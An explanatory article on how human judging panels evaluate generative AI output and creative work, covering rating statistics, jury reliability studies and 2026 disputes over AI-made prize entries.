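# How human judging panels evaluate rapidly improving generative systems

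## What is a judging panel asked to decide, and how is its verdict measured?

A judging panel is any group of people whose verdicts an organiser combines to score or rank works. A dozen musicians at a competition form one, and so do several million strangers voting on a website. Panels now also judge the output of generative systems, the AI models that produce text, images, sound, video and computer code. The firms that build these systems ask people whether a new version beats the old one because machines can't judge much of what the systems make. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on the trade in AI training data, notes that a computer can check whether code compiles and prints what it should, but nobody has an objective test for a good financial analysis or good advertising copy.

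### Four kinds of panel

The most familiar kind of judging panel is the competition jury. At the Queen Elisabeth Competition, a music contest in Brussels, every juror submits marks for all the candidates at the end of each round, according to the contest's jury page, *piano 2025* (2025). Jurors do not consult each other and may not vote for their own students. Their marks decide who advances and who wins.

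An expert panel judges the sort of work its members do for a living. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used expert panels to measure how close AI models come to professional standards on realistic assignments from 44 occupations. Graders from the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work produced by AI models and a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The rankings were used to calculate each model's win rate against the professional. OpenAI, the AI company that created the test, treats these win rates as early evidence of what such models could do in the economy.

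Public voters need no qualifications. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case, a free website where a visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking and also have commercial uses, since the company that now runs the site sells evaluations to AI developers (Arena, *FAQ*). The company, then called LMArena, told voters that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which models they release, but it has an obvious interest in making that claim.

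Paid raters often earn a fee per task, and developers use their verdicts to improve the systems. IT之家's *Anthropic被曝雇1000名人类工程师训练Claude Code* (2026), relaying Business Insider, described about 1,000 software engineers working through the data firm Snorkel AI to improve Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming tool. They write a request, compare the code that two models produce and pick the version they prefer. Each task pays $280 and takes about an hour. Anthropic acknowledges the general practice in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.8, which lists "preference selection" among the jobs that workers on data platforms do for it.

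Expert judges, such as Snorkel's engineers, have training or professional practice in the kind of work they judge, and lay judges do not. The same person can be both within a month. 凤凰网 follows a former journalist and marketing writer who spent a few days writing ideal chatbot answers, with long lists of criteria for what made them ideal. When that project disappeared, the same firm assigned her to score conversations in which Malaysian and Vietnamese users seemed to be practising their English.

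### Absolute and comparative verdicts

A juror who gives a pianist eight out of ten is giving an absolute verdict, a judgment of one work against a standard held in mind. Judges can also give comparative verdicts, in which they see two works together and decide which is better, as when a grader prefers one spreadsheet to another. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison because they saw little hope of getting a large and shifting crowd to apply the same scoring scale.

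Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, put the difference into a small model. A voter sees two answers and perceives their quality as q_A and q_B. The voter also carries a threshold r, the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable. The website's ballot offers "both are bad" as well as a win for either side and a tie, so the voter's rule is:

- reject both answers if the larger of q_A and q_B is below r;
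- otherwise vote for A if q_A is greater than q_B, and for B if it is smaller.

Suppose two voters both rate the first answer 6 and the second 5. If one voter has a threshold of 4 and the other has a threshold of 7, the one with the lower threshold picks the first answer and the other rejects both. They cast different votes even though they agree on the quality of each answer. Only the absolute part of the ballot depends on the threshold r.

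For this reason, comparison is usually the safer method for ranking systems, but it doesn't tell a buyer whether any of them is good enough to use. A panel can pick the better of two tax returns even when both are wrong, so a system can win every comparison in a weak field without producing anything fit to use.

### Blind evaluation

In a blind evaluation, the judges are not told who or what made the work. This matters because people rate work lower when they believe a machine made it. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), 556 people judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau against versions by the AI model GPT-4, with no labels, true labels or false labels. The labels produced a bias of 13.7 percentage points in favour of supposedly human writing. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) surveys similar results for paintings, music and news headlines. In one of those studies, labelling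 work as machine-made lowered people's ratings even though they said they could not tell it from human work.

Removing the label from a work does not always hide who or what made it. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files their graders saw but left the style and content unchanged, and they concede that graders may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A judge who guesses that a machine made the work may mark it down just as if it had been labeled. Music juries, whose members have sometimes taught the candidates, are often not blind, and the rule against voting for one's own students is a partial substitute for blinding.

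### Do the judges agree, and are they right?

Three questions about a panel are easily confused: whether the judges agree with each other, whether a judge would reach the same verdict later, and whether the verdict is right.

The usual measure for the first is kappa, which counts how often judges agree beyond what chance would give. Suppose two judges look at the same 100 pairs of images and choose the same winner in 75 of them. If each judge picks the left-hand image half the time, tossing coins would already make them agree on about 50. With p_o for observed agreement and p_e for agreement expected by chance:

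κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means full agreement, so these judges are halfway between the two. Kappa has no natural pass mark. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI in companies, requires at least 0.6 before a measure may influence a decision. Below that, the grading criteria must be revised. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.6 means that judges agree on 80% of cases. The professional graders in GDPval agreed 71% of the time, which on the same assumption would be a kappa of 0.42.

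Raters can agree on nearly every case and still score close to zero once their agreement is corrected for chance. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a hospital checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.027 because nearly all the answers fell in the same category. Judges who call almost every AI answer acceptable will also agree with each other, even if they haven't read the answers.

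Measuring whether a judge agrees with himself requires a separate test in which he sees the same work twice. *Redundant nerve roots in lumbar spinal stenosis*, a study of how to classify spinal scans, uses the standard design. Six raters each classified the scans on two occasions, and the researchers calculated one kappa for agreement between raters and another for each rater's agreement with his own earlier reading. The two results can differ. If every member of a jury becomes stricter by the same amount over a year, the jurors still agree with each other as closely as before, but they all give the same work lower marks than they did last year. This change over time in the standard judges apply to the same work is called rater drift.

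Neither kind of agreement shows that a verdict is right. If all the judges mistake confident prose for accurate prose, their kappa will still be excellent. Judge error is a systematic gap between what a judge prefers and what is better by the stated criterion. Finding it takes an outside check, such as running the code or looking up the facts. If the criterion is simply what people like, there may be no further fact for the panel to get wrong.

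Disagreement, however, does limit how accurate judges can be. When two judges give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Two judges who agree on 71% of comparisons, as in GDPval, disagree on the other 29%, so on average each must be wrong at least 14.5% of the time. Their average accuracy can therefore be at most 85.5%, but 71% agreement doesn't guarantee a useful minimum.

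### From votes to ratings

A few thousand comparative verdicts among fifty systems are hard to read as they stand. The standard way to condense them is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one strength score, fitted so that differences in score predict who wins a comparison. Leaderboards usually show these scores on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of systems A and B, then

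P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For a 100-point lead the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.640, so A should win 64 votes in 100. Other gaps work the same way:

| A's lead in points | Odds on A | P(A beats B) | Preference margin δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% | 0.014 |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% | 0.071 |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% | 0.140 |
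| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 0.409 |

The last column gives the preference margin, δ, which Lee (2026) defines in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* as the share of judges preferring one system minus one half. A 10-point lead is a tiny margin because the leader still loses 48 or 49 of every 100 comparisons. Lee warns that a panel which fails to find a difference has not shown that two systems are equal, since it may have cast too few votes to detect one.

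Nobody knows the ratings in advance, so software works backwards from the recorded votes to find the ratings that would have made them most probable. Votes that don't pick a winner need some convention. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for instance, counts a tie as half a win for each side and leaves out "both bad" votes, so its ratings don't reflect the only voting option that judges the answers in absolute terms rather than against each other.

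The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every system's rating would leave each prediction unchanged. A rating of 1,300 therefore measures how a system compares with its rivals, but not whether any of them is good.

Placing every system on a single scale also assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, each lead means odds of 1.78 to 1, which multiply to 3.16 to 1, so A should beat C 76% of the time even if nobody has ever compared them. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this rule on 1.8 million public votes and found that it fails for closely related models. The larger version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. On the Elo scale, that is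 a lead of about 105 points instead of 73. This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters' differing tastes do less to even out the result. Correcting for this hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, but it does change the odds between a new version and the one it replaces, which is the comparison a developer cares about most.

### Verdicts as training and as supervision

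Human feedback training means training a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model of those raters, prefer. Usually, raters choose between pairs of outputs, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher on the reward model. Bakshi and colleagues note that most reward models use the same Bradley–Terry form as the leaderboards, but they score one answer to one request instead of a whole system. This training pushes a model towards whatever the raters prefer, even when their judgments are wrong.

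Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. Anyone can say which of two limericks is funnier, but very few people can say which of two long mathematical proofs is sound, and a rater paid for an hour's work will probably judge the proofs by how they read. The methods try to help the judge check the work. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them.

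### Why fast improvement makes judging harder

Judges of generative systems cannot rely on one idea of good work for a whole career, as piano jurors can, because the systems change much faster than piano playing does. Chen and colleagues point out that better models arrived every few months in 2023 and 2024 and that many people used several of them. Their model of a vote shows that every part of an absolute verdict can change at once under these conditions.

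The works change, sometimes without notice. The model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks in June 2023 than it had in March, under the same name. Judges also gain experience. Someone who has read a thousand chatbot answers notices padding and invented facts that a newcomer misses, and so perceives lower quality in an identical answer. Judges also come to expect more, which raises the threshold r. An average score that stays at seven out of ten for two years could mean that the systems didn't improve, or that they improved a great deal and the judges' expectations rose with them.

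Comparative verdicts avoid part of this problem, as long as the older systems stay in the pool. But a fixed opponent eventually becomes too easy to beat. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing their human professional with increasingly strong models when that happens. This would keep the contest close, though a 50% win rate would then mean something different each year.

To tell a change in the judges from a change in the works, researchers need a fixed point of comparison, such as a frozen model, a version that its developer never alters. If people judge its work blind over many months, on similar requests, and their verdicts become less favorable, something other than the model must have caused the change.

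## How reliable were expert juries before generative AI?

Freezing a model lets researchers show judges the same work twice. Wine competitions can do this more easily, because an organiser can pour several glasses from one bottle and check whether a judge scores them alike. Researchers have also tested the consistency of music juries and scientific reviewers, sometimes in planned experiments and sometimes because the rules happened to make a test possible. The results provide a baseline for how consistently trained judges score work made by people.

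### The same wine three times

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted a flight of 30 wines, with three samples from the same bottle hidden among them. Only about one judge in ten placed all three identical samples in the same medal group. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine ratings ranging from bronze to gold.

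The test compares each judge with himself, so differences of taste between judges can't explain the result. A wine may well taste different after a sweet wine or after twenty other glasses, but medals are supposed to be awarded for the quality of the wine itself.

*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* sets out a test that judges pass by giving similar awards to identical wines. The examiner decides whether "similar" allows a gap of one step or more on the scale from no award to gold, and the paper calculates the probability of passing by luck for each setting. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many of those who failed had extensive professional experience in the wine industry.

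### The pianist who plays first

In the Queen Elisabeth Competition piano finals that economists studied, two pianists played on each of six evenings, in an order that the organisers drew at random before the competition began. Because the order was unrelated to talent, it should not have predicted the final ranking. Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996) found in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* that it did, especially in the piano contests. Finalists who appeared first were less likely to finish near the top, and those who played on the fifth day were more likely to.

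Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, examined 132 piano finalists from eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991. Pianists who played on the first evening did worse, and so did those who opened any of the six evenings. He suspects the cause is the compulsory concerto, which is written for the competition and new to the jurors, who may become less severe during the week as they get used to it. If so, this is rater drift within a single week. Opening an evening might also make a pianist play worse. The rankings alone can't separate these explanations, but under both, the playing order, which was drawn by lot, affected the results.

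The order in which finalists played also helped to decide their careers. Highly ranked pianists go on to more success, but that could be because they are better pianists. In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003) used the random order to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of talent. They first predicted each finalist's rank from the slot he drew, then checked whether the predicted rank was linked to later success. Since the slot is unrelated to talent, such a link suggests that the ranking itself affected success.

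Ginsburgh reports the calculation with two measures of success: how many of three record catalogues listed the pianist, and how highly twelve music critics rated him, on a combined scale from 0 to 48. In a simple comparison, each higher place in the ranking was associated with about 1.5 more points from the critics. With the two-step method, the estimated effect of a place was about 2.4 points, though with a wider margin of error. The first step of that method also used the pianist's sex, which is harder to defend than the draw because being a woman could have affected a pianist's career whatever her rank. Still, the catalogue data show an effect in the same direction, and the jury's ranking seems to have influenced careers as well as predicted them.

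### Judging music with the sound off

In 2013 Chia-Jung Tsay published experiments in which people tried to pick the winners of music competitions from six-second clips. Each question presented the top three finalists from one of ten competitions, so guessing would be right a third of the time. *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) reviews the results. In one experiment, 106 people with little or no experience of classical music picked the winner 52.5% of the time from silent video and 25.5% of the time from sound alone. A group of 35 professional musicians did no better, scoring 46.6% with silent video and 20.5% with sound alone. Even when Tsay reduced the video to moving outlines, viewers picked the winner 48.8% of the time.

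Tsay counted an answer as correct if it named the performer the original jury chose, and she had no separate measure of who played best. Her results therefore show that strangers who could only see the finalists matched the jury more often than strangers who could only hear them. The jurors may have been swayed by what they saw. But a pianist in full command of a piece may also look in command, in which case a few seconds of video could reveal more about the whole performance than a few seconds of sound.

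The low scores for sound give reason to doubt the clips. People who learned nothing from the sound would still be right a third of the time, so a score of 20.5% means that the clips misled them. With only ten competitions, the winners' excerpts may have happened to sound less impressive than their rivals'. Chance could also have favoured the winners in the silent clips.

In *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) retested Tsay's finding that people could pick competition winners from silent video. Using nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips and 375 participants, they found that viewers of silent video again beat chance, but by a smaller margin. When they showed pairs of finalists from new clips, viewers of silent video did no better than chance. In a third experiment, they paired winners with competitors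 eliminated in earlier rounds. Participants who could hear the music did well, but silent video did not help.

Vogt and colleagues tried again with excerpts from the semi-finals of four violin competitions, matching the music and the camera work within each set of three. Their 104 participants again did best without sound. But only four competitions met the conditions, so the result still depends on very few performances.

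| Experiment | Guessing | Silent video | Sound only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, people with little musical experience, separate groups | 33.3% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 35.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 33.3% | 38.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, new clips in pairs | 50% | 51.1% | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winners against early losers | 50% | 45.2% | 68.4% | 63.6% |
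| Vogt and colleagues, matched violin clips | 33.3% | 50.5% | 35.1% | 38.0% |

The gap in quality between performers probably explains much of this pattern. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) tested 155 people with performances on piano and on the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese string instrument. For both instruments, the balance between sight and sound depended on how far apart the performers were in quality. A critique of Tsay's paper, published in The Conversation, had similarly suggested that most people may judge music by its sound most of the time and fall back on looks when the choice is hard. Finals involve many hard choices, so looks may still matter there.

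Experience seems to matter in some settings. Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025) found no overall advantage for silent video in Japanese brass band contests. The advantage appeared only among musicians who did not play in brass bands. In the violin experiment, professional string players did better than non-players from sound alone, but only six professional string players took part.

### Two committees, the same papers

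Academic peer reviewers also act as a jury, and machine learning researchers have tested theirs unusually well. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They split on the other 43. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the test on 882 papers, and the committees split on 203 of them, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have split on 35.1%. Observed agreement was therefore 77.0% against 64.9% by chance:

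κ = (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649) ≈ 0.34

The two committees split on fewer than a quarter of papers, but most of their agreement was about rejections. Among the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%. A rerun of the conference would have replaced about half its programme. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite verdicts, so a different panel can reverse even a small panel's unanimous decision.

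The committees disagreed about as often as before, even though submissions had risen more than fivefold since 2014 and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier as the conference grew.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers why the two committees had split on 203 papers, and got answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Authors may also have added to the disagreement. Some wrote careful replies only to the committee that had scored them higher, although the organisers had asked them to answer both.

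### Rejecting is easier than choosing a winner

The committees agreed least about the best papers. NeurIPS selects a few papers for an oral presentation or a short "spotlight". In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for these slots and the other chose 25, with three in common. That is only 8% less disagreement than random selection would produce, compared with 35% less for decisions to accept or reject. Taste may play a larger part in choosing highlights, since the people choosing them also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience. Similarly, Hodgson's wine judges were more consistent about what they disliked than about what they liked.

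Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 papers' review scores with their citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was not significant (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Citations also measure influence better than soundness. But the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

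Arts prizes have a similar record. Ginsburgh compared the Oscars for best film from 1950 to 1980 with three lists of the greatest films, all from the late 1990s. In 18 of the 31 years, the Academy passed over the film that later critics preferred. It did not nominate *Singin' in the Rain*. For the Booker Prize, he counted the editions of each shortlisted novel published 11 to 20 years after the award. Only three of 14 winners had more editions than every other book on their shortlist. Shortlists had roughly four to six books, so choosing winners at random would have done about as well.

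Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, propose that prizes should name about five works and reward them equally. Their Oscar figures overstate the case for this. They compare each winner with the best-remembered of all that year's nominees, and because the winner is itself a nominee, it can at best tie. But the proposal doesn't depend on those figures, because if a panel can identify the best five works but can't order them, ranking them adds mostly noise. The Queen Elisabeth Competition has moved some way in this direction, ranking only the first six of its twelve finalists since 1993.

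### Why more judges help

Suppose each judge's score is the quality of the work plus a personal error. One judge may be tired, and another may dislike slow movements. If the errors are independent, some raise the score and others lower it, so averaging the scores partly cancels the errors but keeps the quality of the work, which is part of every score.

Let r be the correlation between two judges' scores for the same set of works. If the scores have a total variance of 1, then r is the part that the judges have in common and 1 − r is each judge's own error. Averaging k judges leaves the common part alone and divides the variance of the error by k. The share of the average that is common to the judges is then

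r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The right-hand side is the Spearman–Brown formula for a panel's reliability, which is the expected correlation between its average scores and those of a second panel of the same size. With r = 0.3, the reliability is 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68, for five judges and 2.1/2.8, or 0.75, for seven.

A correlation of 0.3 between single reviewers is realistic. In 2021, the average initial scores of the two NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.575. With three reviewers on each committee, that implies a correlation of about 0.31 between single reviewers under the Spearman-Brown formula.

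| Judges | Reliability when r = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

The first few extra judges help most. Going from one judge to seven adds 0.45, while the next thirteen add only 0.15. Cortes and Lawrence found the same diminishing returns when they simulated a conference with more reviewers per paper.

### Errors that judges share

Averaging jurors' scores cancels out their errors only if those errors are independent. If every juror marks the opening pianist half a point too low because none of them knows the concerto yet, the average will also be half a point too low, whether the panel has seven jurors or seven hundred.

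Worse, the formula can't detect a shared error, because it counts everything the judges have in common as if it were quality. Take r = 0.3 again, but suppose that only 0.2 of each score's variance comes from how well the musician plays. The other 0.1 comes from a liking for dramatic gestures that all the jurors share and that has nothing to do with the playing. The formula still gives a panel of seven a reliability of 0.75. But the share of its average that reflects the playing is

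0.2 / (0.3 + 0.7/7) = 0.50

With an unlimited number of judges, that share would rise to two thirds at most. Two such panels would agree perfectly, but gestures would still account for a third of the differences among the scores each panel gave.

The 2014 NeurIPS scores may contain an error of this kind. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into the quality that all of a paper's reviewers saw in it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. With leniency removed, shared quality and personal opinion each made up about half the variance, so r was 0.50. The formula then predicts a correlation of 0.75 between two committees of three, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider 0.50 and 0.55 consistent, but 0.50 is the correlation between single reviewers, and committee averages should agree more closely than that. Reviewers on the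 same committee could have caused the shortfall by influencing each other. They did discuss the papers, but the data don't establish the cause.

Organisers can sometimes turn a shared error into independent ones. Jurors in a concert hall all hear the same pianist first, so adding jurors does not reduce the penalty for going first. Judges working from recordings can each hear the candidates in a different order, as the participants in the violin experiment did. The penalty then falls on a different candidate for each judge and largely averages out.

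### The defence from taste

Jurors can fairly object that much of this treats disagreement as error when it may only reflect different tastes. If one juror values accuracy and another values imagination, they can rank two pianists differently without either being wrong. In that case there is no true ranking, so the average of their marks only reflects the jury's taste, however many jurors are added.

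Cortes and Lawrence defend this subjective element in reviewing. Reviewers have to weigh originality and significance as well as rigour, and people reasonably weigh them differently. A conference could be consistent by accepting the papers with the most references, but its choices would be arbitrary. They also argue that varied mistakes are better than consistent ones, which would shut out the same kind of paper every time. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran alongside the 2021 experiment, even co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better.

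This is a good defense of many of the split decisions at NeurIPS, particularly those on borderline papers and on which papers to highlight. It doesn't excuse a committee that missed a false proof, and it doesn't explain why the same wine judge gave one bottle both bronze and gold, or why a pianist should place lower for being drawn to play on the first evening.

Whether the silent-video results reveal a flaw in judging depends on what the jury is supposed to reward. If stage presence is part of a performance, jurors should respond to it. But most of Tsay's participants believed that sound mattered most, and competition organizers who agree can have candidates perform behind a screen.

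## What happened when AI work entered art, photography and writing competitions?

Juries for pictures and stories can no longer be certain that a person made the work they are judging. Since 2022 they have repeatedly given prizes to AI-generated work, usually without knowing it, and in 2026 several had to defend winners whose authors deny using AI.

### The first cases

In August 2022 Jason Allen won first prize for emerging digital artists at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. He entered it as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", but the two judges did not know what Midjourney was. When they found out, they said they would have given him the prize anyway. The category was open to any art that used digital technology, and Allen kept his ribbon.

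The German photographer Boris Eldagsen won the creative category of the Sony World Photography Awards' open competition in 2023 with a sepia portrait of two women. He refused the prize, saying that an AI system had generated the picture and that he had entered it to find out whether competitions were ready for such images. The organisers replied that the category welcomed experiments and that he had told them before the announcement that he had made the picture partly with AI, but they accused him of misleading them about how much AI he had used. In TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026), Rob Thubron writes that the origin of Eldagsen's picture "seems quite obvious these days".

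In 2024, Miles Astray entered a photograph of a real flamingo, its head tucked out of sight, in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, a photography competition. The jury placed it third, and it won the public vote. Astray then revealed that he had taken it with a camera, and the organisers disqualified him.

All three artists themselves disclosed what they had done. Nobody had asked the jurors to work out where the pictures came from, and Astray's jurors had good reason to think they already knew.

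### Pictures that viewers exposed in 2026

The winning image in a public photography contest in Hohhot, in northern China, showed three street cleaners resting on a bench while one of them poured water from a kettle. After it spread online, viewers noticed garbled characters on the workers' vests, an awkward hand and three suspiciously similar faces. On 14 July 2026 the organiser, the city's federation of literary and art circles, confirmed that the image was AI-generated, withdrew the prize and suspended the contest. Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026) reports that the federation admitted shortcomings in its oversight and judging standards.

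The next day, viewers challenged a piece of calligraphy that had won second prize in a contest in Dongguan, in southern China. They pointed out that the characters were unusually uniform and that every punctuation mark was identical (Li, 2026, *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening*). According to Beijing News, the author denied that AI had made the whole work, saying that the poem was original and that the lettering was produced with Photoshop. The organiser concluded that the work was AI-generated and removed it from the list of winners.

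Guy Alston won the "Neon Lights" category at the Maryland State Fair in August with an AI-altered photograph of a ram. *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest* (Bensimon, 2026) notes that the category let entrants "embellish" their pictures. After an outcry, the fair introduced new rules on generative AI. In *An open letter to the Board of Directors*, Wriston (2026) argued that the winner was not a photograph and had broken the existing rules too. Visitors to the Kentucky State Fair that month also suspected that several winning photographs there had been made using AI, as Compton reported in *Fairgoers accuse some winning Kentucky State Fair photography entries of using AI*.

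Nikon's Small World in Motion, a competition for films taken through a microscope, had clearer rules, which banned AI-generated video and allowed Nikon to ask for the original recording. The 2026 winner, Ning Xu of Tsinghua University, submitted a film as footage of cilia, the tiny hairs that line the airways, beating abnormally in a child with a rare disease. Specialists objected that the cells had the wrong structure and proportions. One researcher told reporters that structures seemed to "pop in and out of existence", and a doctoral student found what looked like an AI generator's watermark in the source image.

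Xu said he had used AI only to pick out features in a greyscale recording, not to generate the cilia or their movement. Pleasantine Mill (2026) wrote in *Please sign and share*, an open letter on behalf of patient groups and researchers, that nobody outside had seen that recording three weeks after the first complaints. The following day, after consulting members of its jury, Nikon ruled that Xu's film had broken its rules on generative AI. Nikon moved a film of a roundworm into first place. Nikon Small World said the decision was not a judgment of Xu's intent.

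The specialists who objected work on cilia every day, and Mill writes that the film confused even them. A jury choosing among hundreds of films, on subjects from sea slugs to dividing cells, can't know each subject that well. But the jury could have asked for the recording before awarding the prize.

### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In the most disputed case, the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, the organiser investigated and upheld the award. The prize is free to enter and open to unpublished fiction from across the Commonwealth. In 2026 it received 7,806 entries, from which readers and judges chose a longlist of fewer than 200 and a shortlist of 25, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Longlisted stories for the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). The judges, who did not know the writers' names, then picked one winner from each of five regions.

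The Caribbean winner was *The Serpent in the Grove* by Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports that the judges praised its "voice of restraint and quiet authority" and its "precise yet richly evocative" language. The literary magazine Granta published it in May with the other regional winners.

On 18 May Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who works on AI, posted that the story looked "100% AI generated". Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, gave the same figure, according to Ara's *Scandal in the literary world* (2026). Other readers pointed to the story's many dashes and repeated descriptions of things as "not this, but that".

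Pangram also checked the winning stories from every year since 2012. According to Scroll.in, a research scientist at the company said it flagged none from before 2025 but three of the five regional winners from 2026. Pangram rated the Maltese writer John Edward DeMicoli's story as entirely AI-written and the Indian writer Sharon Aruparayil's as 88% AI-written. Aruparayil told The Independent that she refuses to use AI in her writing and had sent the organisers material showing how her story developed.

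Nazir also denied the accusation. He said that he dictates his work to speech-to-text software because chronic health conditions prevent him from typing for long, and that he edits little at the keyboard. He argued that detectors mistake polished human prose for machine writing. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* reports both replies, and also that Granta asked the AI model Claude about the story. Claude's output was that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". This is weak evidence, because Claude is a general-purpose chatbot and Granta gave no error rate for it on such questions. Granta's Sigrid Rausing conceded that perhaps nobody would ever know the truth.

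The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, refused to use AI detectors. Its director-general, Farook (2026), explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that feeding them unpublished work raised problems of consent and ownership, and that the prize had to operate on a "principle of trust" until a reliable test existed. The Foundation then spent a month interviewing the regional winners and examining drafts, notes and time-stamped files. On 22 June, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Foundation was satisfied that the winners had not used AI to write their stories. She added that at least seven people had read each story during the judging.

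Nine days later the Foundation named Nazir the overall winner. Louise Doughty, who chaired the jury, called his story original and "deeply moving", according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). By then Granta had ended its partnership with the prize, which dated from 2012, according to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta's partnership with Commonwealth short story*. The Foundation has postponed the next prize until January 2027 while it reviews its rules.

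Some critics thought the jury had chosen a bad story. The Booker Prize winner Marlon James told readers to "forget AI for a second" and look at the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink." Kevin Jared Hosein, who won the Caribbean prize in 2015, thought the metaphors served neither the characters nor the plot. If they are right, the jury misjudged the story's quality, whoever wrote it. Doughty's view also implies that the story's quality doesn't depend on its origin, although its eligibility does.

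### How much weight a detector deserves

Pangram's clean results on the earlier Commonwealth winners are worth a calculation. Five winners a year from 2012 to 2024 make 65 stories, and Pangram flagged none of them. Suppose that it wrongly flagged one human story in twenty, at random. The chance of 65 clean results would then be

0.95^65 ≈ 0.036

or less than 4%, so the true error rate on stories like these is probably lower. Even with one error in twenty, Pangram would flag three or more of five human stories only about once in 860 tries. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for the 2026 results.

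But a detector's mistakes can share a cause, just as a jury's can. Pangram may have done well on the older stories because its developers trained it on prose from the same years, or even on the same stories. Recent writers may also use dictation and grammar software that changes their sentences, or may have picked up habits from the AI text they read. The calculation can't rule out any of these explanations.

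Another common but weaker defence of the accused writers is that AI models have learned the formulas of prize-winning postcolonial fiction, so a detector will flag any writer who uses them. If the formula alone triggered Pangram, it should have flagged many of the earlier winners as well. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) discusses the charge that prize-winning postcolonial fiction follows a formula, and objects that detectors are biased against non-standard English.

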